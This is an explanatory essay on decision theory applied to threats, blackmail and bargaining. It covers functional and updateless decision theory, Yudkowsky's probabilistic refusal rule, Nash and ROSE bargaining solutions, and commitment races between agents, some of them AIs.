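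An agent that pays faces both groups and loses P(*s* + *r*) on average. An agent that refuses faces only the second group and loses H*r*. Refusing is better when H*r* is less than P(*s* + *r*), which is the same as

*s*/*r* > (H − P)/P.

With a price of 10 and a harm of 100, there must be more than nine selective threateners for every unconditional one. The required ratio varies enormously between the examples so far:

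| | Price | Harm | Selective threateners needed for each unconditional one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retro Blackmail** | $100 million | $150 million | more than 0.5 |
| **Alice's advertisements** | $60 | $200 | more than 2.3 |
| **Mechanical Blackmail** | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | more than 999 |

Refusal is easiest to justify when the demand is nearly as bad as the threatened harm, and hardest when meeting a small demand would prevent a disaster. A threatener can therefore weaken the case for refusing by asking for less. Suppose there are 19 selective threateners for each unconditional one. If they demand 10, an agent that refuses loses 5 on average, half as much as one that gives in. If they demand only 5, the agent loses the same amount under either policy.

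The policy also depends on threateners accurately predicting who will refuse. A selective threatener who mistakes a refuser for a payer does as much damage as an unconditional one. In the same example, at a price of 10, refusing stops being worthwhile if selective threateners make this mistake more than about 5% of the time. A refuser wants its opponents to predict it accurately, unlike a player in matching pennies, who wants to be unpredictable.

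Finally, threateners have to recognize the agent as a refuser. Alice's threat is profitable if Bob gives in with a probability above 1/4. Suppose she deals with many agents and can't tell them apart. If more than a quarter of them give in, she threatens them all, and a lone refuser loses $200 instead of the $60 it would have lost by giving in. If fewer than a quarter give in, she threatens none of them, and the refusers protect the others as well. So a policy that nobody can detect helps its holder only if enough similar agents share it. An AI that runs as thousands of copies has an advantage, because testing one copy shows how the others respond.

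The reasoning that protects an agent from blackmail also leads it to blackmail agents that give in. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, from the now-defunct online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a game in which two players can cooperate, defect or launch nuclear weapons. Mutual cooperation gives each player $2, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets $3 and leaves the other with nothing. A launch by either player costs both $100. The second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Suppose the second player uses functional decision theory, while the first uses causal decision theory and can read the second's code. The second player's best policy is then to defect if the first cooperates and launch otherwise. The first player cooperates to avoid a launch and gets nothing.

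### Is it rational to refuse once the threat has arrived?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a person who would be ruined if an indiscretion came out. A blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people, but not infallible. The victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage anyone else. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because a person who refuses would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because the victim has already been blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

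The disagreement is real but narrower than the example suggests. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a functional agent refuses only if the blackmailer would wrongly threaten a refuser less than one time in a million. If the blackmailer predicts well but less accurately than that, the agent would pay the dollar too.

Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly from results, saying that functional agents end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents one compares. Among agents already being blackmailed, those that pay do better, while functional agents do better over a lifetime because they are blackmailed less often. He accepts that an engineer choosing a design should count this advantage, but the engineer would also have to consider whether anyone wanted to punish functional agents.

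Yudkowsky and Soares exclude that last possibility as unfair. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem. They know of no fair problem in which their theory loses to a rival. But they have no formal definition of fairness, and Schwarz suspects that any definition under which the theory never loses has been tailored to it. A causal decision theorist would object that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the box, which the player cannot control.

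He also offers a case in which functional agents seem to do worse. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. The theory therefore tells him to have children, even though he already exists. In blackmail, an agent can gain by being the kind that refuses, but in this case functional agents have worse lives than causal ones.

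One of Schwarz's readers answered that when predictors are very reliable but not perfect, a functional agent loses in fewer situations than it wins. Schwarz agreed that selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population, though not in the case of the father. But he thought it was better to judge a theory by how well it handles a wide range of problems, however they came about. Another defence is that the person holding the letter cannot be sure they exist outside the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real, and that nothing he chose could make him hypothetical.

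His more technical complaint has practical consequences for threats. To evaluate refusing, an agent that in fact pays has to suppose that its decision function gives an output it does not give. This is like supposing that a false statement of arithmetic is true, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that working out what depends on a decision function is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. What depends on it is clear if the blackmailer runs an exact copy of the agent, but much less clear if the blackmailer goes by rough impressions of how similar systems behave, as may well happen in early threats between AIs.

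Schwarz proposes a different way to build an agent that resists blackmail, which is to keep causal decision theory and change what the agent wants. An agent with enough pride would rather suffer the harm than submit, so refusing is rational for it even after the threat has arrived. If submitting would lose the agent 10 and the threatened harm would lose it 100, it would have to dislike submitting by more than 90. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) similarly suggests that an AI could publicly change its goals so that giving in to blackmail became much worse for it. Pride protects an agent under the same conditions as a policy of refusal, since threateners still have to know about it. But a threatener who knows how proud the agent is can threaten something even worse than submission.

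### MacAskill's bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* makes the same objection with higher stakes and no blackmailer. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The agent can see a live bomb in the left box and will burn to death if it takes that box. Taking the right box costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she expected the agent to choose the right box. If she had expected the agent to choose the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent is the last person in the universe.

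Under functional decision theory, the agent should take the left box and burn to death. As a policy, taking the right box costs $100 almost every time, while taking the left box costs nothing except in one case in a trillion trillion, when the agent dies. The left box is therefore the better policy unless the agent values its life at more than $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill regards the recommendation to take the left box as plainly wrong. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the one that brings the most.

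Defenders answer that the principle assumes what is in dispute. Before the predictor made her prediction, choosing the left box had the higher expected value, and an agent following functional decision theory (FDT) acts on that earlier calculation. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends the theory by arguing that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. This explains why FDT recommends the left box, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks a visible bomb is reason enough to choose the other one.

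Any agent that refuses threats can end up in a milder version of this position. If its policy works, it rarely receives threats, so one that does arrive is evidence that the sender misread the agent or never cared how it would respond. In either case, refusing will probably bring on the harm. But if the agent gave in whenever it saw such evidence, senders who threaten only agents they expect to give in would have a reason to pose as senders who make threats regardless of the response.

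### A theory of choices or of commitments?

Both sides agree that if an agent can bind itself to refuse before a threat arrives, it should usually do so. Some sympathizers therefore suggest that updateless and functional decision theory are theories about which commitments to make. On this view, an agent should make one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It will then act much like an agent that follows functional decision theory, without needing to believe that each refusal is rational in itself or that its choices affect the past. MacAskill accepts that it may sometimes be best to be an agent that follows functional decision theory, even if the theory is wrong about what to choose.

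The philosopher Derek Parfit had separated the two questions in the 1980s. In his story, a man on a desert island is enslaved by someone who has a bomb and always carries out threats. The man frees himself by visibly becoming someone who always ignores threats. One day the enslaver forgets this and threatens to blow up the island over a coconut. The man ignores the threat and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the man to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it that day.

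Yudkowsky and Soares reject this separation. They argue that a functional agent acts as it would have committed itself to act, so it needs no device to bind it. In the Arbital article's example of what can happen otherwise, a causal agent expects to face Newcomb's problem. It would pay $100 beforehand for an assistant to threaten to shoot it if it took both boxes, then pay another $100 to make the assistant leave when the time came to choose.

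The question about commitments is more useful to a developer, who chooses the design before any threats arrive. But the philosophical dispute also matters in practice, because an agent that considers refusal irrational at the moment of decision has a reason to look for a way out of its commitment, and a threatener who expects it to find one will go ahead. Retro Blackmail adds a problem of timing. A causal agent that makes a general commitment today to refuse threats will count only the commitment's effects on predictions made from later versions of itself, so it will still give in to someone who studied an earlier copy unless the commitment explicitly covers that case.

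### Recognizing exploitation

A policy of refusing threats is only useful if the agent can tell a threat from a hard bargain or a warning. According to Arbital, nobody has proved that agents reasoning in this way would settle into ignoring blackmail, partly because blackmail is hard to define. If the definition depends on whether the threatener would enjoy carrying out the harm, threateners have a reason to change their own preferences so that they would. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* points out that an agent built to hate giving in might still need to bribe some of its enemies to become allies, and that it is not straightforward to rule out giving in to threats while allowing such bribes.

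Kokotajlo has suggested that an agent could recognize exploitation with a trained classifier instead of a definition. The agent maximizes expected utility as usual, but whenever it plans, it also uses the classifier to judge, for each situation it imagines, "would this constitute me being exploited?" It does not take actions that trigger the classifier strongly enough. Alternatively, the agent could treat being exploited as an enormous loss, which Kokotajlo suspects may be equivalent.

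Such a detector can miss exploitation, or it can mistake honest offers for exploitation and make the agent refuse good deals. Suppose that one proposal in a hundred is exploitative, and that the detector misjudges 1% of exploitative proposals and 1% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, it will miss one exploitative proposal and correctly reject the other 99, but it will also reject 99 honest ones, so half of its refusals will be mistakes.

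That is a good record against opponents who do not know the detector's weaknesses. But a stronger adversary with a copy of the agent could reword a demand until it got past the detector. The average error rate would then be a poor measure of the agent's safety, because the adversary needs to find only one mistake.

Kokotajlo is aware of this danger, but thinks the problem may not be very hard. He expects an agent facing a much more intelligent adversary, or one that can simulate it in detail, to be in serious trouble whatever its design. As a partial remedy, he proposes that the detector count it as exploitation when another party has used a simulation of the agent to find terms it would accept. The agent could revise the detector as its understanding improved, if it also used the detector to check the reasoning behind each revision, so that nobody could talk it into creating a loophole.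 With these safeguards, he argues, such an adversary could exploit the agent only if the agent did not know about the simulation. An AI would be in that position if someone had secretly copied its weights.

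## How can an agent turn down an unfair demand without always ending in conflict?

In an Ultimatum game over $10, a responder known to refuse anything under $5 can expect an even split, while one known to accept anything can expect $1. But if the proposer sincerely believes that its fair share is $5.01, a flat refusal leaves both with nothing. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, suggested a middle policy of refusing unfair offers just often enough that the proposer can't expect to gain by making them.

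### Refusing with a set probability

Suppose the responder thinks an even split of $10 is fair, but the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer expects 6p dollars, which is less than $5 when p is below 5/6. The responder therefore accepts with probability just under 5/6, so the proposer averages just under $5 and would have done slightly better by offering an even split. The responder averages about $3.33, compared with $4 if it always accepted. The deal fails about one time in six, so together they lose about $1.67 on average.

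For an offer of *q* dollars below $5, Yudkowsky gives the example formula

p = (5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01.

Without the exponent, the proposer would average exactly $5 from any demand and have no reason to prefer the fair one. The exponent makes its average fall slightly as the demand grows. The table compares the formula with people's behaviour in an experiment that Yudkowsky cites:

| Offer to responder | Acceptance rate (formula) | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Acceptance rate (people) | Proposer's average against people |
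|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 20% | $1.80 |

People refuse low offers much more often than the formula requires, which may make sense if some responders are softer than others. Suppose most responders accept a $3 offer 70% of the time, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, but some accept it 90% of the time, which gives $6.30. If the proposer can't tell them apart and more than one in 14 is soft, offering $3 earns the proposer more on average than offering $5. The other responders then have to refuse more often to make the low offer unprofitable.

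The experiments don't show that people reason this way, and some responders were too lenient to deter low offers. Those who scored well on a test of reflective thinking accepted 92% of $4 offers, so proposers averaged $5.52 by offering them $4 and only $4.95 by offering $5. But people are far more likely to accept $2 if they know that the proposer could not have offered more. This fits Yudkowsky's rule, since refusing cannot discourage an offer the proposer did not choose.

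A proposer can use the same rule. If it faces a robot that rejects everything below $9, it can offer $9 with a probability of at most 55%, so that nobody gains by building such a robot. Yudkowsky limits this advice to robots that somebody designed, since a farmer, for example, has no reason to reject a poor harvest as unfair. The rule also does not depend on when the other side committed itself, and Yudkowsky expects it to end commitment races.

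The refusals are not meant as revenge. In a version of the rule quoted in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, Yudkowsky points out that an unfair offer could be an honest mistake, so the responder should not try to destroy everything the proposer hoped to gain.

The same calculation works for threats. In the game of Chicken described earlier, suppose both drivers consider it fair that both swerve and get 0. A driver who has committed to going straight gets 1 if the other swerves and −10 if they crash. The other driver should therefore swerve with a probability just under 10/11, so that committing yields slightly less than 0 on average. The other driver then averages about −1.8, compared with −1 for always swerving and −10 for never swerving.

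The rule helps much less against Alice's advertisements. The fair outcome is that she makes no threat and gains nothing. As calculated earlier, she profits from the threat if Bob gives in more than a quarter of the time, so he has to refuse at least three times in four. He then loses about $165 on average, not much less than the $200 he would lose by always refusing. The rule prevents most conflicts when the threatener would lose a lot by carrying out the threat, but few when the threatener would lose little.

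### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed an earlier version without random refusals. In his example, two agents play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They earn 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. The first agent demands to defect once while the second cooperates throughout, which would give the first 14 and the second 9.

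Accepting 9 is better than getting 8, but it would encourage others to make the same demand. Yudkowsky's agent may still accept a deal that gives it 10 and the other agent 11, because the other agent then gets less than its fair 12. The agent accepts less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than its own.

To apply this policy, the agent has to know what other options the other side has. Suppose a proposer whose $6 demand is refused can make it once more to another responder with the same policy. The proposer then averages about $5.83, so the demand becomes profitable, and both responders would have to refuse more often to prevent this.

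Now suppose that both the proposer and the responder think their own fair share of the $10 is $6. The responder thinks the proposer should get $4, so it accepts a demand for $6 with a probability just under 2/3. The proposer averages just under $4, the responder gets about $2.67, and about $3.33 is lost. The loss grows quickly as the two views move apart:

| Each side's idea of its own fair share | Highest acceptance rate | Average loss |
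|---|---|---|
| $5.05 | 98% | $0.20 |
| $5.50 | 82% | $1.82 |
| $6 | 67% | $3.33 |
| $7 | 43% | $5.71 |
| $8 | 25% | $7.50 |

The proposer could avoid the risk by asking for only $4, which the responder would certainly accept. In a single deal, this would be slightly better for the proposer. But if others knew it gave way like this, they would have a reason to claim $9.

In the comments on the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each side whatever the other thinks it should get. In this example, both would get $4 for certain, which is better for both than Yudkowsky's rule. A reader objected that each agent's idea of fairness would then affect only the other's payoff. Even slight spite could lead an agent to decide that the other's fair share was zero, since it would lose nothing by doing so, whereas Yudkowsky's small penalty gives it a reason not to.

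*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) gives a more formal version of the idea. Each agent has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The agents choose among the outcomes that are in every set, and pick one for which no alternative there is better for all of them. The post proves that the sets always overlap if each agent has an acceptable response to anything the others might do and these responses meet certain mathematical conditions, including a form of continuity.

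In one of its examples, full cooperation gives each agent 1, but each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each agent therefore limits the other to 0.8, minus a tenth of any amount by which it gets less than 1.1 itself. Both end up with about 0.77, so the disagreement leaves each with nearly a quarter less than full cooperation would have. The procedure can also leave several equally acceptable outcomes, in which case it picks one arbitrarily.

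Yudkowsky presents his rule as an informal suggestion, and nobody has derived it from a theory of rational choice. He proposed it in response to Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can both remove every incentive to lie about one's preferences and always reach an outcome where neither side can do better without hurting the other.

### Why the power to harm pays

Yudkowsky's rule does not determine what is fair. One well-known standard of fairness is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails.

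Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $10 and get nothing if they fail to agree. The solution is $5 each, because 5 × 5 is the largest product. Now suppose Alice can make failure cost her $1 and Bob $5. The solution becomes $7 for Alice and $3 for Bob. Each is $8 better off than if the talks failed, so the product is 64, compared with 60 for an even split. Alice gains $2 just by being able to do harm. In a simple division of money, she gains 50 cents for every dollar by which failure would hurt Bob more than her.

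Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations in which both sides can make threats. Each side commits in advance to what it will do if they fail to agree, and the two threats together set the disagreement point. Suppose Bob can also do harm, at a cost of $2 to himself and $3 to Alice. In each pair below, Alice's figure comes first:

| Who threatens | If talks fail | Nash's solution |
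|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | $5, $5 |
| Only Alice | −1, −5 | $7, $3 |
| Only Bob | −3, −2 | $4.50, $5.50 |
| Both | −4, −7 | $6.50, $3.50 |

Each does better by threatening, whatever the other does. If talks then failed, they would lose $11 between them, more than the $10 they were trying to divide. In the theory, talks don't fail, because both foresee the solution and agree to it. The theory also requires some way of forcing them to carry out their threats, since neither would want to once talks had failed.

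*Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* extends this approach to many players, with each group choosing a joint threat. Its solution is closely related to the Shapley value, which gives each player the average amount they would add to a project if the players joined in random order.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects that solutions of this kind encourage agents to invent ever worse ways to hurt each other. If two agents can pay each other, one that finds a way to do $1,000 of harm at no cost to itself can demand $500 for not using it. Diffractor blames the assumption that more options should never leave an agent worse off. In Chicken, for example, a driver whose car was built without a steering wheel has an advantage, and would lose it if given one.

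Diffractor first considered allowing only fallback plans that each side would want to carry out if talks failed. In the example, Alice and Bob would each rather do nothing than carry out their harmful threats, so this rule excludes the threats and they return to an even split. But many games, including Chicken, have several such fallbacks, and the two sides prefer different ones. A reader also objected that agents who choose whole policies, as updateless and functional decision theory recommend, might well go straight in Chicken if bargaining broke down, so ruling this out would be a mistake.

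### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal is the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It assumes that agents can pay each other and that a dollar is worth the same to each of them. For two agents, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Imagine that one agent has the initiative. It considers each of its possible actions and what the other would earn by simply doing what was best for itself in response.
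2. The agent with the initiative offers to pay the other just enough to match those earnings, if the other instead does whatever gives them the largest joint total. It picks the action that lets it keep the most.
3. The other agent gets the rest of the largest total that the two could produce together.
4. Repeat the calculation with the other agent having the initiative, and average the results.

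If T is the largest joint total, and S₁ and S₂ are the amounts the first and second agents could each keep if they had the initiative, the first agent's ROSE value is T/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2. The agents choose the actions that produce T, without actually taking turns, and one makes a transfer to the other so that each ends up with its ROSE value.

For example, a factory can earn $40 with a cheap process that does $30 of damage to a neighbour, or $35 with a clean process that does no damage. The clean process gives the larger joint total but costs the factory $5 in earnings. Under ROSE, the neighbour pays the factory that $5. Under Nash's theory of threats, the factory uses the cheap process as its fallback and the two split the $25 joint gain from switching equally, so the neighbour pays $17.50, which is the $5 plus half of the gain.

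If the factory finds a way to do another $100 of damage at no cost to itself, Nash's theory raises the payment to $67.50, while ROSE keeps it at $5. Under ROSE, the neighbour still pays to prevent damage the factory would have caused for its own profit (only a warning, in the terms used earlier), but pays nothing extra to prevent damage the factory would threaten only to get money.

Under ROSE, the agents also always achieve the largest joint total, none gets less than it could guarantee itself without an agreement, and small changes in the payoffs change the result only slightly. Diffractor proved that ROSE is the only solution satisfying five conditions in the special case where one agent acts and the other can only pay. The argument for ROSE is less conclusive when both can act.

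ROSE does not protect agents against every threat. Diffractor's proof covers only harm that one agent can inflict regardless of what the other chooses, but most threats depend on the other's choice. Suppose Bob can run a project worth $10 to him and nothing to Alice, or one worth $2 to him and $6 to her. Under ROSE, he runs the first and keeps the $10, even if Alice can destroy $9 of his earnings whichever project he chooses.

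But if she can destroy $9 only when he chooses his favourite project, her sabotage would leave him with $1 from that project. With the initiative, she could choose this sabotage and keep $6, because Bob's best remaining option is worth only $2 to him. Without the initiative, she would get nothing. Her ROSE value is therefore $3, which Bob pays her to let him run his favourite project undisturbed. More destructive sabotage would not get her more, because her gain depends on what his compliance is worth to her. Conditional threats therefore still earn her money, but making them more severe eventually stops helping.

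Diffractor also adapted ROSE to bargaining over things other than money by using an imaginary currency to compare the two sides' gains. A worse disagreement point then matters only if it changes the most that one side could demand before the other walked away. Alice and Bob still get $5 each from their $10 with or without threats, provided neither can be made to pay in extra money. Both sides do at least as well as they would on average if the winner of a coin toss chose any outcome the loser would accept. But a problem can have several ROSE solutions, so the agents could still disagree about which to use.

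### Whose idea of fairness?

Agents can also disagree about which bargaining solution is fair. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, for example, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to get. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten hours on a powerful computer to divide. Alice can use all ten hours, but Bob can use only five. Every usable hour is worth the same to each of them, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The three solutions give different results:

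| Solution | Alice's hours | Bob's hours | Chance that Bob accepts if he thinks 5 each is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6⅔ | 3⅓ | just under 75% |
| ROSE | 7½ | 2½ | just under 67% |

Even if both agents follow a respectable theory and neither is trying to exploit the other, talks could fail a quarter or a third of the time. Each agent also has a reason to favour whichever theory gives it more. *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) studies which bargaining norms a society could most easily sustain if people could break them at a cost. The answer can be Nash's solution, Kalai-Smorodinsky, an equal split of the money, or something else, depending on what people are assumed to be able to do.

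The number of parties can also be unclear. If a project needs both an owner and a worker, the Shapley value gives each half the profit. If the owner splits into two agents and the project needs all three, each gets a third, so the owner's side gets two-thirds. An AI that can divide its work among copies might be able to increase its share in the same way.

An agent could instead revise its idea of fairness whenever its offers failed, but others would then have reason to keep refusing until it gave them more. Yudkowsky's rule therefore works best between agents that already have similar ideas of fairness, for example because their developers agreed on a standard beforehand. Safe Pareto improvements, which can make failed bargaining less harmful, do not depend on such an agreement.

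## What happens when both sides rush to commit first?

A commitment helps an agent only if the other side adjusts to it. If two agents about to bargain would each adjust to the other's commitment, each has a reason to commit before it finds out what the other has done. Daniel Kokotajlo called this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), though people had discussed versions of the problem since 2009.

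The race takes place between the agents described earlier that both bully and give way, because they ask only what will happen next and ignore how their options arose. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than the usual one. (In a looser sense almost everyone is a consequentialist, since "I broke a promise" can count as a bad consequence.)

Kokotajlo describes a board game in which a friend announced that he was committed to making Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo made a certain move. Kokotajlo refused to comply. A consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense might well have backed down, and a friend who knew this would have had a good reason to try the threat.

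Both agents would gain by learning more about the world and about bargaining before they committed. But each does better by committing a little before the other does. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns to either pass, which makes a pot of money grow, or take the larger share and end the game. They do best together if both keep passing, but each wants to take the money one turn before the other would. Agents in a commitment race therefore commit earlier, and with less knowledge, than is good for them as a pair. Kokotajlo thinks the stakes justify far more work on preventing disaster, though he does not think disaster is the default result.

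### First in whose order?

Here "first" refers to the order in which each agent makes its own discoveries and decisions, not to clock time. A consequentialist gives way to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses.

Suppose one company finishes an AI in January and another finishes one in June. If the June system studies the January system and sets its demands based on what it finds, the January system in effect committed first. But if the January system spent the spring working out what its future rival would probably demand, and lowered its own demands to suit, then the June system in effect committed first, even though it had not yet been built.

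An agent can lose the chance to commit first just by thinking about its opponent, even if it receives no message. Faster hardware does not necessarily help, because it also lets the agent discover sooner the facts it would have done better to ignore.

### Refusers are in the race too

A policy of refusing threats is also a commitment, and it also works best if the agent adopts it early. Suppose Alice can bind herself to run her advertisements unless Bob leaves the market, whatever he has committed to. Bob can bind himself to stay, whatever she has committed to. Using the earlier figures, with Alice's payoff first:

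| | Bob has committed to staying | Bob has not committed |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice has committed to the threat** | −$100, −$200 | $300, −$60 |
| **Alice has not committed** | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

If Bob waits, Alice will see that he is uncommitted and threaten him, and he will lose $60. Suppose he thinks there is a one in five chance that she has already committed to her threat without checking whether he has committed. Committing now costs him $40 on average, so he commits. Alice also thinks there is a one in five chance that Bob has already committed. Committing to the threat without checking earns her $220 on average, and if she waits, she expects him to commit first and leave her with nothing. So she commits too. She runs the advertisements, he stays, and they lose $300 between them, although neither miscalculated.

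With these figures, Bob should commit blindly if he thinks the chance that Alice has already done so is below 30%. Alice should commit blindly if she thinks the chance that Bob has already done so is below 75%. She can take a bigger risk because she loses little by making her threat and could gain a lot.

Kokotajlo makes the same point in general terms, arguing that an agent has an incentive to commit before thinking about what others will do, whether the commitment is designed to exploit others or to make the agent harder to exploit. In Derek Parfit's island story, for example, becoming a threat-ignorer freed the man only because the enslaver had foolishly not threatened to disregard any such change.

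Two agents can also end up fighting when neither wants to exploit anyone. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and find they have locked themselves into all-out war. If they were dividing the ten computer hours from the earlier example, the disputed amount would be an hour and forty minutes.

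### When knowing more earns less

Vladimir Slepnev devised a game in which the better predictor loses. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, a human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing. The AI follows updateless decision theory and can simulate the human completely.

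The human knows little about the AI except that it predicts very well. The human reasons that if they write 9, the AI will foresee this and write 1. The human writes 9, the AI writes 1, and the human leaves with nine times as much money as the AI. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that an agent can lose by being better at predicting. The human gains something like a first-mover advantage by being unable to simulate the AI while still knowing that it predicts well.

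The human's reasoning works only if the AI gives the best reply to whatever number it predicts the human will write. If the AI always wrote 5, a human who knew this would write 5 too. A human who hadn't heard of this policy might still write 9, and both would get nothing. Two humans who each believed the other could read their mind would also both write 9 and get nothing.

The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem if the player can work out what the predictor did. The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* (2015) compares two cases using Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic never proves anything false. The predictor puts $1 million in the closed box only if it finds a proof that the player will take that box alone. The player searches for proofs about what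 each choice would earn.

| Predictor searches | Player searches | Player takes | Player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proofs in Peano arithmetic | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | One box | $1,000,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | All proofs in Peano arithmetic | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first case, the player cannot retrace the predictor's whole search, but it can use its stronger axioms to prove that the predictor will be right. It concludes that if it takes only one box, the million will be in that box.

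In the second case, the player has more computing power than the predictor, so it can check every proof the predictor checked and work out what is in the box. Once it knows the contents, it takes both boxes, because doing so earns $1,000 more. The predictor uses its stronger axioms to prove that the player will do this, and leaves the box empty. The extra computing power hurts the player because it lets the player learn the predictor's decision before making its own. A reader pointed out that the player in this case has no proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes may be reasonable given what it knows.

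### Thinking longer or staying unexploited

Martín Soto, who worked on the question with the decision theorist Abram Demski, argues that updateless decision theory doesn't remove the problem. The theory looks like the obvious remedy because an agent that follows it relies on its prior, the beliefs it started with, and so doesn't have to give the best reply to what it learns.

An agent faces a bet on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, someone asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, they give the agent $1,000, but only if they predict that it would have paid on heads. Once the agent sees heads, it has nothing to gain by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads.

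Soto then replaces the coin with the question of whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, which the agent can answer by calculation alone. To keep the $450, the agent must ignore the answer, just as it ignored the coin. But it can't ignore every calculation, because an agent that never acted on the results of its own thinking would be helpless.

Predicting what an opponent will do also requires calculation. In Chicken, as described earlier, a driver known to adjust to the other gives the other a reason to commit to going straight, and ends up with −1. A driver who goes straight regardless gets 1 if the other gives way and −10 if they crash. Going straight is the better policy for a driver who thinks the chance of a crash is below 2/11, or about 18%.

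An updateless agent goes straight if its prior puts that chance at 10%, but gives way if its prior puts it at 30%. Two agents that both start at 10% crash, even though both have applied the theory correctly. The theory requires an agent to trust its prior but doesn't specify what that prior should be. Because agents have an incentive to commit early, the prior may reflect only a few moments' thought.

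Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because the same problem arises in that decision. Either the decision depends on what the agent has learned, so others can influence it, or it doesn't, and the agent is relying on its prior again.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to fear information, because it responds to each discovery as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees that such an agent can learn whatever it likes. He thinks the difficulty is deciding in advance which discoveries to let affect its actions, and that no rule for this is right for every prior. One of his readers proposed letting calculations, but not observations, affect actions. Soto answered that some agents might still expect to gain by breaking this rule, and that an agent would want to follow it only if it was confident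 that the others would too.

Superintelligent systems may not find a way around this. Soto points out that some tasks have a fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, while others get harder as the agent becomes more capable, such as beating a copy of itself. He thinks that reaching agreement with other superintelligences is closer to playing a copy, because greater intelligence helps each side find new tricks as well as new ways to cooperate. His argument still allows for practical solutions. For instance, agents might notice, before they commit to anything dangerous, that whole areas of thought are almost always safe to explore.

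### Would sensible agents race at all?

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Under his rule for dividing $10 in the Ultimatum game, unfair demands don't pay, no matter when the other side committed. He compares the race to a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where standard theory says two perfectly rational agents must both defect. He refused to believe this and looked for a better theory, and he recommends being just as suspicious of the idea that whoever commits first must get $9. He finds that idea especially implausible when the winner is supposed to be the agent with less computing power.

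Kokotajlo agreed with most of this. An agent that reasons in Yudkowsky's way cares about how a demand arose, so it isn't a consequentialist in the narrow sense. But Kokotajlo worries that developers may not build such agents. Anyone who asks an expert for a theory of rationality is likely to hear about causal decision theory or Nash equilibrium, both of which recommend giving the best reply to what others do. An AI could also learn to reason this way early on, because it works well when the agent is alone and in many dealings with others. By the time the AI could change itself into something wiser, it might already be in a race to commit first.

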